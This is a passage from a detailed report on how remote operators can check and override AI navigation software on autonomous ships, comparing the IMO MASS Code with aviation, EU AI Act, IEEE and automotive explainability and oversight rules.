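Losing the link is also more serious at sea. Waymo's cars can pull over and wait for roadside staff to collect them, but a crewless ship far from the coast may have nobody nearby. If the link fails just after an operator sends a wrong answer, the operator may be unable to correct it, so the ship's software should keep checking the last answer against new sensor data.

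Waymo's training only partly applies to ROCs, because its agents take single requests from a common pool and may know nothing about the minutes before a question arrives. An ROC operator who has followed the ship through a watch has more context, but may also be tired or busy with another ship. An ROC could use replays of recorded events in its simulator tests, as Waymo does in training, and count wrong "No" answers separately because they remove a precaution.

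Ships may need more protection from human error than cars do, because a ship has to obey an override, whereas Waymo's software may reject an agent's advice. Designers could keep the override and still treat an answer differently from a command. If an operator reports that a boat isn't fishing, the software can check this against the camera image and keep its margin if the two conflict. If the operator takes the helm and steers towards the boat, the software should obey, but it can sound an alarm and show the operator the conflicting image.

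## What does the international code for autonomous ships require?

A ship that follows the MASS Code has to let a person override its navigation software. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111). Remote operators should also be able to understand what the software reports and verify its decisions. But the Code sets no maximum takeover time, minimum image quality or limit on ships per operator, which leaves much to the authorities that approve each ship.

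### Which ships, and from when?

IMO invited governments to apply the Code from 1 July 2026, but they don't have to. The Code covers cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety. Broadly, these are ships of at least 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) on international voyages. Governments may apply it to smaller ships "as far as practicable". The Code doesn't cover passenger ships, warships or high-speed cargo craft.

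Few of the vessels that already use autonomous or remote functions fall within that scope. Yara Birkeland and Marit trade within Norway, and the 24-metre Reach Remote 1 is far too small. Norway could still choose to apply the Code to them.

Work on the Code began in 2018, when three IMO committees started reviewing how existing rules would apply to autonomous ships, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships* reports that a binding version is planned for drafting in 2028, adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) records that several delegations called those dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group conceded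 that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption.

### From normal operation to a contingency plan

An ODD sets the limits of a single system, such as the camera lookout. The Code adds an operational envelope, which sets the limits of the ship as a whole, including how it copes with foreseeable faults. A ship in growing difficulty can pass through four conditions:

1. Normal operation. The ship and its systems are within their limits.
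2. Degraded state. One system leaves its ODD, but the ship stays within its envelope. For example, fog blinds the camera while the radar is still good enough for the area.
3. Fallback state. The ship leaves its envelope and enters a condition that its designers defined and assessed in advance.
4. Contingency plan. The fallback state isn't enough, so the crew or the ROC follows an emergency plan.

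A ship that has left its envelope without reaching a fallback state is in what IMO calls an unsafe state.

The ship should notify the crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state. It should also raise an alert when a critical system is about to leave its ODD, which gives the operator some time to check the evidence before the ship changes its behaviour. These alerts work only if the system detects when it is reaching its limits, which a hidden fault can prevent.

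### Who should be able to do what?

The table lists the provisions that matter most for checking.

| Provision | Who | What they should be able to know or do |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight (8.7) | Crew and remote operators | Understand the system's output, verify its decisions "as appropriate" and override it |
| Human-centred design (9.2) | Designers | Fit the system to its users' skills, tasks and workplace |
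| Data quality (9.9) | Designers | Keep data accurate and intact |
| Data logging (9.10) | Authorities and accident investigators | Obtain a complete record, including automated decisions |
| Transparency (9.13) | Nobody named | See how systems operate and make decisions |
| Explainability (10.4) | "Relevant personnel" | Understand the technology, its development and its operation |
| Controllability (10.7) | Crew and remote operators | Check the accuracy of the output at any time and take over |
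| Voyage plan (16.4.1) | The master | Verify and approve the plan and any change to it |
| Situational awareness (16.4.2) | Nobody named | Get access to the system's information and analysis |
| Remote control station (18.2.3) | Remote operators | Receive enough accurate data to do their job |

The navigation software may not use a voyage plan until the master has approved it, so this approval works as a release. The software doesn't need advance approval to avoid a collision. It should act in good time and follow the COLREGs, which leaves the operator with a veto. The Code doesn't define where an avoiding turn ends and a change to the voyage plan begins. A 30-degree turn that lasts a few minutes probably counts as a permitted deviation, but a detour around a fishing fleet might need the master's approval.

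The operator should have "ample time and sufficient information" to become aware of the situation and take control. Yet operators should always be able and prepared to take over an autonomous function without risk to the task. Taken literally, this second expectation is very hard to meet, because a takeover can last more than 20 seconds even in a simplified trial.

The Code allows one ROC to operate several ships, which makes the work harder still. Each ship then needs its own document setting the minimum crew, on board and ashore, and the ROC needs an overall staffing plan approved by every flag state involved (the countries where the ships are registered). The screen should keep alerts from different ships separate, and the operator should be able to pass one ship's alerts to a colleague. In an emergency, dedicated operators should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency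 is over. An ROC therefore needs spare staff, though the Code doesn't specify how many.

### Must the operator have access to raw sensor data?

The Code doesn't mention raw sensor data. Under the closest provision, in the navigation chapter, the system should make "the information obtained and all analysis accessible as necessary". The provision doesn't specify who needs access or when it is necessary, so a flag state could decide that a radar sweep is part of the information obtained, or it could equally accept a list of tracks.

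The software principles nearly require a real check. Operators should be able to verify the accuracy of the system's output at any time, and the software should help by providing timely indicators of task status. But a status indicator can't show that a report is accurate. In the Trondheim trials, an indicator reading "tracking: normal" could have stayed lit while the software followed two tracks for one tugboat.

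The rules on fire are stricter. IMO wants the means of confirming a fire to be independent of the means of detecting it. If a smoke detector raises the alarm, a camera could confirm the fire, but a second message from the same detector couldn't. For stability, either an independent function or a person should continuously supervise the control system and be able to detect its failures. The navigation chapter has no equivalent requirement for reports of other vessels, even though failing to detect a vessel or misjudging its position can also sink a ship.

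The fire rule would adapt easily to vessels. The means of detecting a vessel should be independent of the means of confirming it. Some small boats will show up on only one sensor, so the ship would need to keep clear of them until they are confirmed.

One reasonable argument against naming particular data is that the Code is meant to be technology-neutral. A rule that required camera images might exclude something better, such as a second tracking program on shore. A requirement for independence would avoid this problem by leaving the choice of sensor or program to the designer.

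The connectivity chapter could also determine what an operator sees. Designers should rank the data that the ship and ROC exchange, so that the most important data get through when the link is weak. If camera images rank below routine machinery readings, the operator will lose the means to check a report while reports keep arriving. The ranking belongs in the concept of operations, the document that describes how the ship will work, so an approving authority can examine it before the ship sails.

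### Must the AI explain itself to the operator?

The software has to be explainable, but it is unclear whether the software must give the operator a reason for each manoeuvre. Section 10.4 calls for transparency and explainability at all stages of the software's operational life and for all decision-making processes. Read on its own, the section seems to cover the reason for a particular manoeuvre, such as a turn to starboard.

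The next sentence sets a more modest aim, that "relevant personnel" should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates, with the help of auditable methods and documentation. Good training and a good manual could achieve most of that without any explanation on the operator's screen. The Code defines neither transparency nor explainability, so both readings are possible.

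The chapter on alerts is more specific. An alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and choose a response. An audible alert should also lead the operator to a display that can show its cause on request. This would help an operator who has just switched from monitoring another ship, but a routine course change might not raise an alert at all.

The Code also has no test of whether an explanation is faithful, so a display could pass inspection even if the reasons it showed did not influence the manoeuvre.

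Under the code, ships should keep logs for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions afterwards. The logs should be given to the flag state or accident investigators on request, but the operator on watch has no corresponding right to see them.

Logging a planner's reasons takes little space. Suppose a planner such as SB-MPC compares 52 candidates every 5 seconds and stores seven costs for each as 4-byte numbers. Over 30 days, that comes to:

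52 × 7 × 4 × 518,400 ≈ 755 million bytes

This is about 0.8 gigabytes. One uncompressed 1080p camera would produce about 480 terabytes in the same period, or 1.6 terabytes if compressed to 5 Mbit/s. A shipping company will therefore be tempted to keep the reasons but only compressed images. Investigators could then establish why the ship turned, but perhaps not whether a small boat was visible in the original image. Saving uncompressed images around each alert and evasive turn would be a compromise that needs little extra storage.

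### Must a human be able to override at any time?

Under the code's equipment requirements, a person should be able to override the navigation system from any place where navigation can be controlled. The override should be simple and work immediately. It should also be independent of the navigation system, because a fault in the navigation software could otherwise disable the override as well.

The word "immediately" is still open to interpretation. Semantic Lookout, designed around a 2024 draft of the Code, blends the joystick's command with the software's for a set transition time, and a flag state would have to decide whether that is immediate enough.

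On a crewless ship, an override from shore also depends on the link. IMO wants the connection to keep its full capacity after any single failure, which in practice suggests at least two links. If each is down 1% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both will be down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. Jamming, a storm or a bridge overhead could cut both at once and raise that figure. If both links are down, the ship should enter a fallback state when necessary, and nobody can override it until a link returns.

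Only one place can have control at a time, and both the ship and the remote operations centre (ROC) should clearly show which place that is. This prevents two operators from steering against each other. It also means that a colleague in another centre who spots a mistake can't correct it directly, and has to call the person in control or arrange a transfer of control.

The Code protects the human's authority over the machine but has no matching safeguard against a bad override. It doesn't settle whether software may reject a command to steer onto a charted shoal, a question Porathe left open.

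### What do flag states and classification societies decide?

Overall, the code requires an autonomous ship to meet the level of safety expected of a conventional ship. The company seeking approval must agree with the flag state on how to measure this, and must carry out a risk assessment and test the ship. The flag state, or a recognised organisation it authorises, then issues one certificate for the ship and another for each ROC that operates it. Recognised organisations are usually classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and inspect them.

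| Question | What the Code provides | What the approving authority has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| What must the operator see? | "Sufficient and accurate data" | Whether tracks are enough, or images and radar sweeps too |
| How quickly must a takeover work? | In a time that minimises risk | A time limit for each kind of hazard |
| How good must the link be? | Adequate for safe operation | Capacity, delay and reliability |
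| How many ships can one operator supervise? | Enough staff to operate each ship safely | A number, and who helps when two ships call |

The model record for an ROC has entries for the link's capacity, delay and reliability, but none for the sensor data that reach the operator. An ROC could therefore complete its paperwork without recording what its operators can check.

Classification societies can supply some of the missing figures, such as Bureau Veritas's 2,500 ms limit on video delay. That limit is useful, but a link can meet it and still lose much of the picture, as one did in Emden. The Code refers to common requirements of the International Association of Classification Societies, but these concern computer systems and cyber resilience.

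Leaving the details open lets an authority be stricter about a ship in a busy strait than about one in mid-ocean. It also lets two flag states approve very different ROCs for similar ships, and a company could register its ship with the less demanding state.

Under the Code's approval process, the test plan should consider incorrect and unexpected inputs, and remote operators should take part in realistic tests before certification. An authority could combine the two by feeding false tracks into the system and measuring how many the operators catch. The Code doesn't require this measurement, so a ship could pass because its software handled the bad input well, without anyone learning whether its operators would have noticed it.

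Software updates are another gap. An update that may affect the software's compatibility, security or stability can trigger a new survey. It is less clear that a retrained camera model would trigger one if it ran reliably but made different mistakes from the old one. Operators who had learned to distrust the old model's reports of dredgers might then watch for the wrong errors.

### The dispute over the human element

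IMO uses the term "human element" to mean how people's skills, workload and fatigue affect safety. Drafts of the Code had a chapter on it, and governments argued for years about what the chapter should contain.

In March 2025, Germany prepared a proposal to narrow the code's chapter on the human element. EU member states received it as the Council of the European Union's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025). The draft lists the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom as co-sponsors. It also lists three groups that represent seafarers: the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations, the International Transport Workers' Federation and the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners.

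The co-sponsors argued that a single chapter had led to gaps and duplication. The provisions on human-centred design had already moved to the chapter on system design, and IMO had agreed that remote operators' working conditions were a matter for the International Labour Organization. The co-sponsors wanted the remaining chapter to cover manning and training, and proposed checking the rest of the Code against IMO's human element checklist.

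The adopted chapter largely follows this plan. It is now chapter 14, "Manning, training and watchkeeping", and its stated purpose is almost identical to the draft's. In May 2026, the Cook Islands objected that the Code still took too little account of the human element, and asked what would happen to seafarers whose jobs disappeared.

The objection is partly justified for remote checking. The section on human-centred design is a single sentence. The 2025 draft also had a provision for designers to ensure that remote operators would not be overburdened by too many systems and interfaces, but the adopted chapter does not. Workload is now covered mainly in an annex, under which the approval documents should allow it to be evaluated. The adopted text is better than the draft on handovers, however. Both provide for remote operators to be familiar with a ship before starting a watch, but the adopted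 text also gives them time to establish situational awareness.

Governments disagreed about qualifications too. The chapter calls for remote operators to be qualified at least to the level of STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training, but elsewhere it provides only that a flag state "may" consider STCW standards for roles in an ROC. It also lets a flag state treat the ROC as an extension of the ship's bridge, so that watchkeeping rules can apply ashore. One delegation argued that nobody had enough experience with ROCs to decide this, but the working group kept the text.

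Remote operators need extra training in the systems they will use. The chapter doesn't mention practice in recognising false reports, although experiments suggest that people mainly get better at catching the kinds of failure they have practised.

The Code also leaves open whether one master may be responsible for several ships at once. An IMO working group had supported the idea in principle, but the 2025 proposal was to defer it until there was more experience. Each ship may have only one master at a time, and the master must be on board if anyone else is.

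### The experience-building phase

These open questions have been left to an "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies are to report how the voluntary Code works in practice. The committee also postponed Saudi Arabia's proposed provisions on the interaction between humans and automation to this phase. Guidance on training is to come during the phase, and binding standards later.

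In May, the working group ran out of time to design the phase, so IMO gave the task to the committee's December 2026 session, with draft instructions to produce a reporting template and plan a database. Japan had proposed a standard feedback form, while One Sea, an industry association, wanted standardised data and strict deadlines. Other participants warned against making the reporting too burdensome.

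The data collected will affect what the binding Code can specify about checking. Accident reports alone would reveal little, because few ships will take part and most undetected errors cause no harm. Companies could also report how long takeovers last, how often operators reject the software's statements, and how many planted errors they catch in a simulator. An ROC could collect most of this during normal work and training, and regulators could then replace "ample time" and "sufficient information" with figures.

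## Which explainability requirements have been proposed for transport AI?

An explainability requirement has to specify who receives an explanation, what it contains and when it arrives. In the fishing-boat encounter, a useful explanation would reach the remote operator before the ship turns and include something to check it against, such as a radar sweep or a camera crop. Researchers and regulators have proposed many requirements for ships, aircraft and cars, but few cover all of these points.

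### Proposals for ships

Glomsrud and colleagues (2019), in *Trustworthy versus Explainable AI in Autonomous Vessels*, distinguish between explanations for developers, assurers, end users and outsiders. Assurers are people who examine a system independently, such as a classification society's inspectors.

Each group would ask a different question about the fishing boat. A developer might ask which part of the image led to the label, and an assurer might ask how often such labels are wrong in fog. The operator, an end user, needs to know whether the boat is there. The boat's crew, who are outsiders, need to know whether the ship has detected them.

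Glomsrud and colleagues also argue that trustworthiness is wider than explainability. A ship that explained every turn perfectly would still be untrustworthy if its radar often failed. In Ranjan and colleagues' summary, trustworthiness depends on matching the types of explanation to the needs of different users. Slides by DNV GL (2019), the Norwegian classification society now called DNV, list reliability, safety and accountability among the things that make AI trustworthy.

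Sorting explanations by audience helps designers avoid giving operators a tool meant for developers, such as a heat map of image pixels. It doesn't determine how quickly an operator needs the explanation or which data should come with it.

*Human-Centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Marine Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (Veitch and Alsos, 2021) discusses in more detail what each group needs. It draws on research at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), including work on milliAmpere2, an 8-metre passenger ferry designed to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim.

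| Audience | What they need |
|---|---|
| Operators | The AI's current state and intention, where the AI's control ends and theirs begins, and when to intervene |
| Passengers | Confirmation that the ferry sees other objects and avoids them |
| Small craft without AIS | Confirmation that the ferry has seen them |
| Larger vessels with AIS | Clear information about what the ferry intends to do |

Passengers learn to use the ferry through an analogy with an elevator, which they also call by pressing a button. The analogy doesn't explain how the ferry avoids a kayak. Veitch and Alsos accept this omission because people can use an AI successfully without knowing its inner workings. That is reasonable for passengers, who don't steer. Operators don't need to know how a neural network works either, but they do need to know which sensors a track is based on.

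Operators do need to know the AI's state and intention. In the harbour trial of Semantic Lookout, for example, several participants didn't know whether the AI was already steering. But the AI itself reports its state and intention, and an AI that has mistaken a wave for a boat can't tell the operator when to intervene. The paper lists live sensor data as a need for developers but not for operators, although it also discusses data displays for control centres.

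Veitch and Alsos developed their approach from examples of research projects and did not test it in an experiment. It is a good guide to what different people may want to know, but it doesn't show that the explanations help anyone catch an error.

DNV's more recent work is mainly for companies and assurers. DNV's *Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a position paper of 2026, argues that a single assessment before a system enters service isn't enough, because models, data and operating conditions change. DNV (2026) describes four foundations for assurance:

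- a model of the whole system, including the people who use it
- a risk model that breaks the system into manageable parts
- arguments that link each claim about safety to evidence and assumptions
- assurance that continues for as long as the system is in use

Suppose a company claims that its camera software detects small boats within 2 km. Under this approach, the company would link the claim to test results and state its assumptions, such as daylight and moderate waves. If the company retrained the software, it would have to review the evidence again. This would help fill the MASS Code's gap on retrained models.

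An assurance file can help an operator decide what to check, though it can't show whether there is a boat ahead now. For instance, if the evidence covers only daylight, the operator should be more careful with the software's reports at night. DNV sells assurance, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that AI needs more of it, but the argument about changing software is sound.

### Aviation: explanations with a deadline

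The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has more detailed guidance on explanations for the people who use an AI during operation. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning calls this operational explainability. The objectives include the following:

- The explanation is clear and valid.
- The user can employ it to judge whether the AI's decision or action is appropriate.
- The amount of detail suits the task, the situation and the user's expertise.
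- The designer decides when the explanation appears, taking into account how urgent the situation is.
- The user can ask for more detail.
- The system indicates how reliable its output is.

These objectives come close to what a remote operator needs. When the fishing boat is nine minutes from its closest approach, the display could show radar sweeps and compare several courses. At 48 seconds, it might show one camera crop, the planned path and the time left.

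Evidence from ships supports leaving the timing of explanations to the designer. Jose and colleagues report that the four officers who tested contrastive explanations had mixed views on when these should appear. One thought comparing manoeuvres would be more valuable on large ships, which respond slowly, so each choice has greater consequences. An explanation timed for a small ferry may therefore appear too late on a tanker.

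The objectives have two weaknesses. An explanation could meet them using only data that the AI has processed, so a false track could still come with a clear and timely explanation. An indication of reliability is useful only if it separates good output from bad, which the confidence scores in the Caskade experiment failed to do.

The concept paper is guidance, but in November 2025 EASA published its first proposal for AI rules, a set of detailed specifications on what it calls AI trustworthiness. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the framework covers explainability and human oversight and classifies AI systems by how much authority they have. An assistant that suggests a route would therefore be in a different class from a system that shares decisions with the pilot. The requirements also depend on how a failure would affect safety.

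The proposal is general, and EASA planned a second one for 2026 to connect it to existing aviation rules, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that by September 2026 the public consultation on the first proposal had closed, but EASA had not yet responded to the comments or issued the second proposal, so neither was law yet.

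A new edition of the concept paper in June 2026 extended the guidance to advanced automation. AVweb quotes EASA as noting that users of such systems may be "either remotely present, or not present during the operation". The first case resembles an ROC, so this edition may become the most useful aviation guidance for ships.

In a paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, EASA says that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough. The person also needs training, a clear responsibility, alerts, and a workable way to override the system and recover from a problem. The remote agent in Austin who answered "No" was also in the loop.

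### How far does the EU AI Act reach?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets general rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the companies that use them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Each system must also come with instructions that cover its accuracy, its limitations and how people should oversee it.

Article 14 deals with the people who oversee the system while it is in use. They should be able to:

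- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, distinguish two conditions for oversight. The overseer must know enough to understand what the system is doing and have enough power to intervene. An operator who can stop a ship but can't tell whether its AI is wrong meets only the second condition. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers both.

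Article 14 has gaps when the check is remote. It sets no time within which a person must be able to interpret an output, and it doesn't require evidence from a source the AI didn't use. Being "aware" of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, because even experienced people often followed wrong advice in experiments.

The Act is much stricter about AI that identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Article 14 generally forbids acting on a match until at least two people have separately verified it. The EU can therefore legally require people to verify a particular output, but it did not do so for navigation.

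The AI Act's high-risk rules also affect transport mostly indirectly. Cars, aircraft and ship equipment have their own EU safety laws, and EU bodies must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write new technical rules under those laws for AI that serves as a safety component. This has already led to a proposal in aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* cites the part of the Act that contains Articles 13 and 14 as a reason for the agency's rulemaking.

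The EU AI Act's requirements apply to ships through the Marine Equipment Directive, which covers equipment such as radars but not whole ships or remote operations centres (ROCs). An operator in Horten therefore can't demand a camera image by citing Article 14, on human oversight. Someone would first have to turn the article into a technical standard for navigation equipment, and that standard might not cover the screens on shore.

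The EU has also delayed the high-risk rules. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The rules create no direct duty for a ship's navigation software on either date.

### A standard with levels

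IEEE 7001 is a voluntary standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, published by the engineering association IEEE. It covers five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. For users, the levels are:

1. The user gets information about how the system works, with example situations.
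2. The user gets interactive training material.
3. The user can ask for a brief explanation of what the system has just done.
4. The user can ask what the system would do in a given situation.
5. The system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanation to the user's needs.

These levels are easier to test than a general call for transparency. An inspector can press the button and see whether an explanation appears. But the standard lets whoever specifies a system choose the level, so a ship could meet a low target with a manual and some examples.

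Level 3 would help an operator understand a turn that has already begun. Level 4 is better suited to preventing a bad turn, because the operator could ask, "What would you do if the boat had its nets out?" If the answer is a different course, the operator would have reason to check for nets before the ship turns.

The standard's definition of transparency requires the information to be honest and relevant to the causes of the system's behaviour. That rules out unfaithful explanations, but even level 5 doesn't require independent sensor data.

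### Rules for automated cars

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, was the first UN regulation for cars that can drive themselves without constant supervision. It covers automated lane keeping on motorway-like roads. Its information requirements protect a driver who is in the car but may be doing something else while the system drives.

The car has to show the driver whether the system is active and ask them to take over when the system reaches its limits. If the driver doesn't respond, the car begins a manoeuvre to reduce the risk, such as slowing to a stop in its lane, but it normally has to wait at least 10 seconds after the request.

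Ten seconds may be too short for a proper check. Saghafian and colleagues cite a review in which people often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking over a car. At 130 km/h, the car covers about 360 metres in the first 10 seconds. The regulation has the car keep driving during the request and then slow down by itself, so safety doesn't depend on the driver understanding the situation in time.

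The regulation doesn't require the car to give a reason for a takeover request. This makes some sense for a driver, who can look out of the windscreen. A remote operator who received only a takeover request would know that something was wrong but would have no explanation to check.

Germany's Road Traffic Act comes closest to a rule for remote checking. Since 2021, it has allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas under the oversight of a "technical supervisor", a person who can be elsewhere. When a vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example because a parked lorry blocks the lane beside a solid line, the law provides for the following sequence:

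1. The vehicle puts itself into a minimal-risk condition, which normally means stopping in a safe place.
2. It proposes one or more manoeuvres to the supervisor.
3. It supplies data that allow the supervisor to assess the situation.
4. The supervisor assesses the manoeuvre and releases it only if the data are good enough and the manoeuvre doesn't endanger traffic.
5. If the supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle has to refuse it and stay in, or return to, a minimal-risk condition.

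The rule requires adequate evidence for the decision, so the supervisor may not release the vehicle if the video is frozen or a lorry hides the oncoming lane. The vehicle must also enter a minimal-risk condition if the radio link fails.

The law doesn't require the data to come from a sensor separate from those the vehicle's software used, so the supervisor could see the same misleading picture. The supervisor can also misread a good picture, as may have happened in Austin. The vehicle's duty to refuse would help only if its own sensors revealed the danger.

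Ships could use the German sequence for actions that can wait. After avoiding the fishing boat, the ship could hold a safe course, propose a return to its route, and send a radar sweep and a camera image with the request. For an urgent avoiding turn, the operator would need the same data, but would be able to veto the turn instead of having to release it.

The table compares the rules and standards.

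| Rule or standard | Who gets the information? | What do they get? | When? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's explainability objectives | Pilots and other users | An explanation that helps them judge the AI's output | At a time the designer sets according to urgency | Guidance |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Companies that use the AI and people who oversee it | Instructions, and the means to interpret, override and stop the AI | Before and during use, with no time limit for a check | Law, but mostly indirect for transport |
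| IEEE 7001 | Five groups, including users | Anything from a manual to continuous explanations | Depends on the level chosen | Voluntary |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | The driver | The system's status and a request to take over | Normally at least 10 seconds before the car starts its fallback manoeuvre | Binding for vehicle approval in countries that apply it |
| German Road Traffic Act | The remote technical supervisor | A proposed manoeuvre and data for assessing it | Before the vehicle carries out the manoeuvre | Law in Germany |

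The German rule ties a decision to data about the situation, while EASA's objectives make the designer plan how much a person can take in before the deadline. A maritime rule could combine the two and add the independence already expected under the MASS Code when a crew confirms a fire.

### Could testing replace explanations?

Some doubts about these requirements apply to explanations in general. Inga Strümke, an AI researcher at NTNU, argues in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Intelligence explained* that it is impossible to explain something complicated in simple terms. She compares the attempt to drawing a cube as a square, which loses a dimension. Every explanation is a simplification, and somebody has to decide what to leave out.

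Developers usually decide what a ship's explanations will leave out long before the encounter, so they can't know which omitted fact will matter to the operator. Contrastive explanations, for instance, leave out the drawbacks of the chosen course. A simple reason can also make a doubtful plan look settled, and reading it takes time that the operator could spend on the radar picture.

Strümke also rejects the idea of trusting AI. She says trust is for those who can act as players, and that asking whether to trust a machine is like asking whether to have confidence in a quadratic equation. The DNV GL slides, by contrast, say the conditions for trusting a technology are similar to those for trusting a person or an institution. Strümke's view is the safer starting point for a remote check, because an operator doesn't need to trust the software but does need to know when its output is wrong.

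A sceptic could conclude that regulators should require thorough testing rather than explanations. Testing measures what the system does, so a fluent but false explanation can't improve the result. Tests can also cover collisions and equipment failures that would be too dangerous to stage at sea.

Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, describe a way to test navigation software in a simulator. One program generates traffic situations and runs the software through them. Another scores the results against rules such as the COLREGs. A search program then uses the scores to create new situations in which the software is likely to do badly. Human testers set up the process, examine unusual results and spot-check individual cases.

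The same paper, whose authors all work at DNV, is frank about the limits. One is the number of possible situations. Suppose three other vessels each have a distance, bearing, course and speed, and each of these 12 quantities can take five values. That gives:

5¹² ≈ 244 million situations

At one simulation per second, a single computer would need almost eight years to run them all. Adding a fourth vessel would raise this to more than 4,800 years. These numbers don't include weather, currents or broken sensors. Testers therefore have to choose which situations to simulate, and they may leave out one that arises once in 100 years.

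Scoring maneuvers against the COLREGs is also difficult, because the rules use terms such as "safe speed" and "ample time", which experienced mariners interpret according to the circumstances. A program needs a numerical threshold, and a turn that passes at one threshold may fail at another. It is also hard to show that the software is as safe as a human navigator, because nobody has a good measure of how safe human navigators are.

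Even excellent test results leave the operator's question open. Suppose the software makes no serious mistake in 3,000 simulated encounters, chosen at random from the kind the ship will meet. A standard rule of thumb divides 3 by the number of tests, so the true error rate is probably no more than:

3 / 3,000 = 1 in 1,000

Successful simulations can help an authority decide whether to approve the ship, but they don't show the operator whether the software is wrong in the present encounter. If the software reports a vessel based on only one weak radar echo, a thermal image can help the operator check whether the vessel is there, while another 3,000 successful simulations can't.

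The reply to the sceptics is therefore right that operators need evidence about individual decisions, which testing doesn't supply. But as Fok and Weld argue, an explanation provides that evidence only when the operator can compare the explanation with something else.

A set of questions that Saghafian and colleagues take from an earlier review helps to divide the work. A transparent system should let its user ask:

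- why it did A instead of B
- when it succeeds or fails
- when the user can trust it
- how the user can correct an error

Test results best show when the system fails and when its output is dependable. A comparison of two courses can explain why the ship chose one of them, and the operator can correct an error with the override. The four questions do not cover whether the fishing boat is really there. The operator needs sensor data to check that, and a requirement that covers only explanations could leave that data out.

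Sensor data are also selected, since somebody decides which images the ship sends. Strümke's objection still applies less to them, because an operator who finds a camera crop unclear can request a wider view or data from a different sensor. Asking the software for more reasons would only produce more output from the system being checked.

Testing and explanations can support each other. Tests can show that the camera software often mislabels dredgers, so the operator knows to check that label first. An explanation can show testers that the software made the correct turn because it detected a vessel that didn't exist, a fault they would miss if they scored only the ship's path.

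Regulators should also have explanations tested before requiring a particular kind. Ranjan and colleagues found that explanations significantly improved understanding in every driving study in their review that measured it, but they report a notable lack of validation for the explanations proposed for ships. A rule prescribing one format now could keep an untested display in use for the life of a ship. It would be safer to require the sensor data behind each urgent decision and let designers show in timed tests which explanations help operators use that data.
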